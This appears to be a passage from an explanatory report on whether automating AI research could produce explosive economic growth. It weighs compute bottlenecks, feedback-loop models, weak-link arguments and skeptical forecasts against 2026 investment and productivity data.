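Holding the number of chips fixed makes the model too optimistic in one way, because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking. If A doubles and a company runs twice as many AI researchers, each gets half as much computing power for experiments. Research effort would then grow more slowly than A, and in the worst case, where every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, it wouldn't grow at all.

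How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, for instance by working out in advance which ones aren't worth running. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so the estimate reflects how well human researchers made up for a shortage of chips. Agents could be better or worse at this.

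The assumption of fixed chips is too pessimistic in another way, because AI can also lead to better chips and more of them. Forethought, a research group, describes three feedback loops that could operate once AI has automated AI research. It gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and about 80% for making more chips. It thinks acceleration is even more likely when all three loops work together. These percentages are judgments rather than measurements. The loops also differ in speed, since a company can start using a better algorithm within days, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

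In the earlier model, progress slowed down when λ was 1 and β was 1.25, but buying more chips can reverse this. If each doubling of software efficiency raises AI companies' revenue enough for them to buy 37% more chips, the number of AI researchers rises by a factor of 2 × 1.37 ≈ 2.73 with each doubling. That is more than the 2.38 needed to make up for ideas getting harder to find, so the doubling times go back to 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. With 19% more chips per doubling, progress would continue at a steady pace.

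So software progress that would slow down by itself can speed up if customers' money buys enough chips. This is why premise 4 matters, but only purchases that result from better AI count as part of the loop. Chips that investors pay for in the hope of future profits also speed up research, but only while the investors stay hopeful.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026), a paper by nine economists, treats a larger set of loops in the same way. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak connection weakens the whole loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If 1% better AI raises revenue by 0.8%, and 1% more revenue raises chip purchases by 0.5%, then 1% better AI raises chip purchases by 0.4%.

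Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. In the July note, METR's two researchers, who are also among the nine economists, call these estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much improvements in models speed up algorithmic progress, which premise 1 depends on. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

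The paper also raises a problem for premise 2. An AI system could become very good at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. It is much easier to score how fast a system trains a small model than how well it runs a hospital ward or settles a contract dispute. If AI improved mainly on the benchmarks, premise 1 could hold for years while the price of most skilled work barely changed.

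### When growth becomes explosive

Four economists give the most complete version of the Boom Loop argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They model an economy in which several sectors do research and each can benefit from the others' results. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

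In their model, ideas get harder to find in every sector. Technological feedback works against this, because research and automation in one sector make research in another more productive. So does economic feedback, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns. This extends the earlier condition, that λ − β must be positive, to a network of sectors with money flowing between them.

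*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, points out that an older model by Aghion and others has the same two outcomes, fading or explosive growth. Standard economic theory allows both, so the disagreement is about the size of the parameters.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of work in other sectors automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years.

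Only the second assumption is modest. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents still often needed human help, and people still decided what to research. The simulation assumes full automation and doesn't predict when it will arrive, so "within six years" doesn't mean by 2032. Past AI progress also came while budgets and computing power were growing very quickly, so it's hard to know how much of it came from research alone.

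### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives the best-known reason to expect slower growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as they had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

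This is the limit from the 100-day project in the previous section, applied to the whole economy. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and if one task is limited, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of the others.

Suppose σ is 0.5, all tasks are equally important, and AI makes some of them 100 times as productive while the others stay the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

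1 ÷ (share automated ÷ 100 + share not automated)

| Share of tasks automated | Increase in total output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the last 1% of tasks adds as much output as automating the other 99%. The gains would be larger if people moved from automated tasks to the remaining ones, but most of the benefit would still come late.

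Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how fast this might happen. They first use US data to measure how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth from then to 2023. (Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.) Automating a task helps mainly because machines keep improving at it, much faster than people do.

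So far this supports the Boom Loop. The model also contains what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, in which automation leads to more ideas and those ideas to more automation. But when they project historical patterns into the future, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with about 2% for the past 150 years.

In their other projection, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth then does explode, with incomes becoming infinite, but not until automation reaches the last weak links, around 2060.

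These dates are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks companies had automated each year. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers may change. Past automation is also an uncertain guide, because earlier machines took over particular tasks, while a sufficiently capable AI could learn nearly any task that people do on a computer. But even the projection with the fastest automation is decades slower than the six-year simulation.

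Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as automation of tasks advances fast enough. They need that condition because, with weak links, AI has to keep spreading to new tasks to keep raising output. Suppose AI becomes a million times as productive at a fixed 5% of tasks. If σ is 1, output roughly doubles (1,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2) and continues to rise as AI improves. If σ is 0.5, output rises by 5.3% and then stops, however good the AI becomes.

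The two groups disagree less than their different dates suggest. Both find that growth can explode if automation goes far enough, and Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth. The main question is how long the hardest tasks will take to automate, and research on software alone can't answer it. Writing perfect code doesn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, or get a town to approve a power line.

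Economic models that assume fewer obstacles produce much faster growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes an Epoch AI model in which growth surges more easily than expected. It contrasts economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with forecasts that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output would multiply by nearly 14 in ten years.

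### The case against double-digit growth

Several people at AI companies have predicted growth of this kind. Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "Probably not". They believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but argue that it will take much longer to affect GDP. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

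They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual American rate. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Growth of 15% rather than 5% would produce a completely different world within one working life, which can be easy to miss when comparing annual rates.

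Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. When machines replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer holds back production, and companies can grow by building more machines. But they say this requires five assumptions to hold at once:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
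- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

The assumption about spending is the least obvious. Suppose the automated half of an economy grows by 30% a year and the other half by 1%. Total growth is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1 = 15.5%. But when automated goods become very cheap, people may spend less of their income on them and more on childcare, live music or houses in good locations. If the automated part shrinks to 10% of spending, total growth falls to 3.9%, even though that part still grows by 30% a year.

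The fourth assumption matches a warning from Jones, who says weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its dangers. A chain breaks if one link fails, so an attacker using AI could do great damage by breaking into just the financial system.

The conclusion needs all five requirements to hold. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance, all five would hold 33% of the time. At 60% each, that falls to 8%. But an AI system that could do nearly all research could probably do many other jobs as well, so all five are more likely to hold together than they would be if they were independent. The chance could still be low, because people's preferences and planning rules don't depend on how capable AI is.

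Davidson and colleagues' simulation partly answers the first assumption, since it requires only 5% automation outside software research. But when weak links are added, automation has to spread quickly, which is much the same condition as in the case against the simulation.

Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies are extrapolating from their own surroundings. Programming changed a great deal within a year, and many other jobs didn't. That may explain some of the enthusiasm for Shumer's essay, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, because programmers could be seeing early what will happen to everyone else.

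They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. This is a weaker claim than their forecast. They would still win the bet if growth reached 12% in 2032, even though they consider growth that high extremely unlikely. They also acknowledge that GDP doesn't capture everything AI might change. If a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor, a student may learn more while measured output falls.

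### The economic evidence in late 2026

Premise 4 has the most visible support because of the scale of investment. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres, power systems and chips from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on railways, highways or telecommunications during those booms.

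So far, this spending has added little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on foreign chips, the spending adds only $30 million to GDP because imports are subtracted.

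Rising share prices had a similar effect by making shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, the construction and the stock market boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman cautions that these figures come from a single model.

These effects also don't support the Boom Loop argument, because they come from demand, as people and companies buy more, whereas premise 3 is that AI will help the economy produce more. Building a data centre would raise GDP even if it stayed empty. With the economy already near full employment, extra demand mainly raises interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

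Evidence that AI is raising productivity is much weaker. A more hopeful article from February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), reported that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that, according to a Stanford economist, the country was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. The J-curve theory is that a new technology disappoints at first because companies spend time and money on retraining staff and reorganising work, and the benefits come later.

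In the Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues question how much of that rise came from AI. They conclude that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, so AI is unlikely to have changed the national figures much. The effects on employment were also small and mixed. AI's clearest effect was on prices, since demand from data centres had made memory chips and other goods expensive enough to raise headline inflation.

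Most of that analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the heavier use of agents that followed. Carollo and colleagues also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. Furman, writing in November with more recent data, believed AI had begun to raise productivity slightly, but said the signs were debatable and hard to see.

Weak productivity figures are consistent with the Boom Loop. If most of the gains arrive only after AI can do nearly every task, the early years of a growth explosion could look much like 2026. Under the J-curve, a technology with ordinary effects would also produce weak figures at first, so the data can't yet distinguish between the two. The figures do count against the expectation that February's models would raise growth within months.

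Under premise 4, higher output pays for more investment, but in 2026 the investment came first, largely because investors expected AI to earn money later. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering. Money from investors buys the same chips as money from customers and can speed up research just as well, but it can disappear before the output arrives. In Furman's simulation, the end of the data centre boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would reduce GDP by roughly as much as the boom and the gains had raised it.
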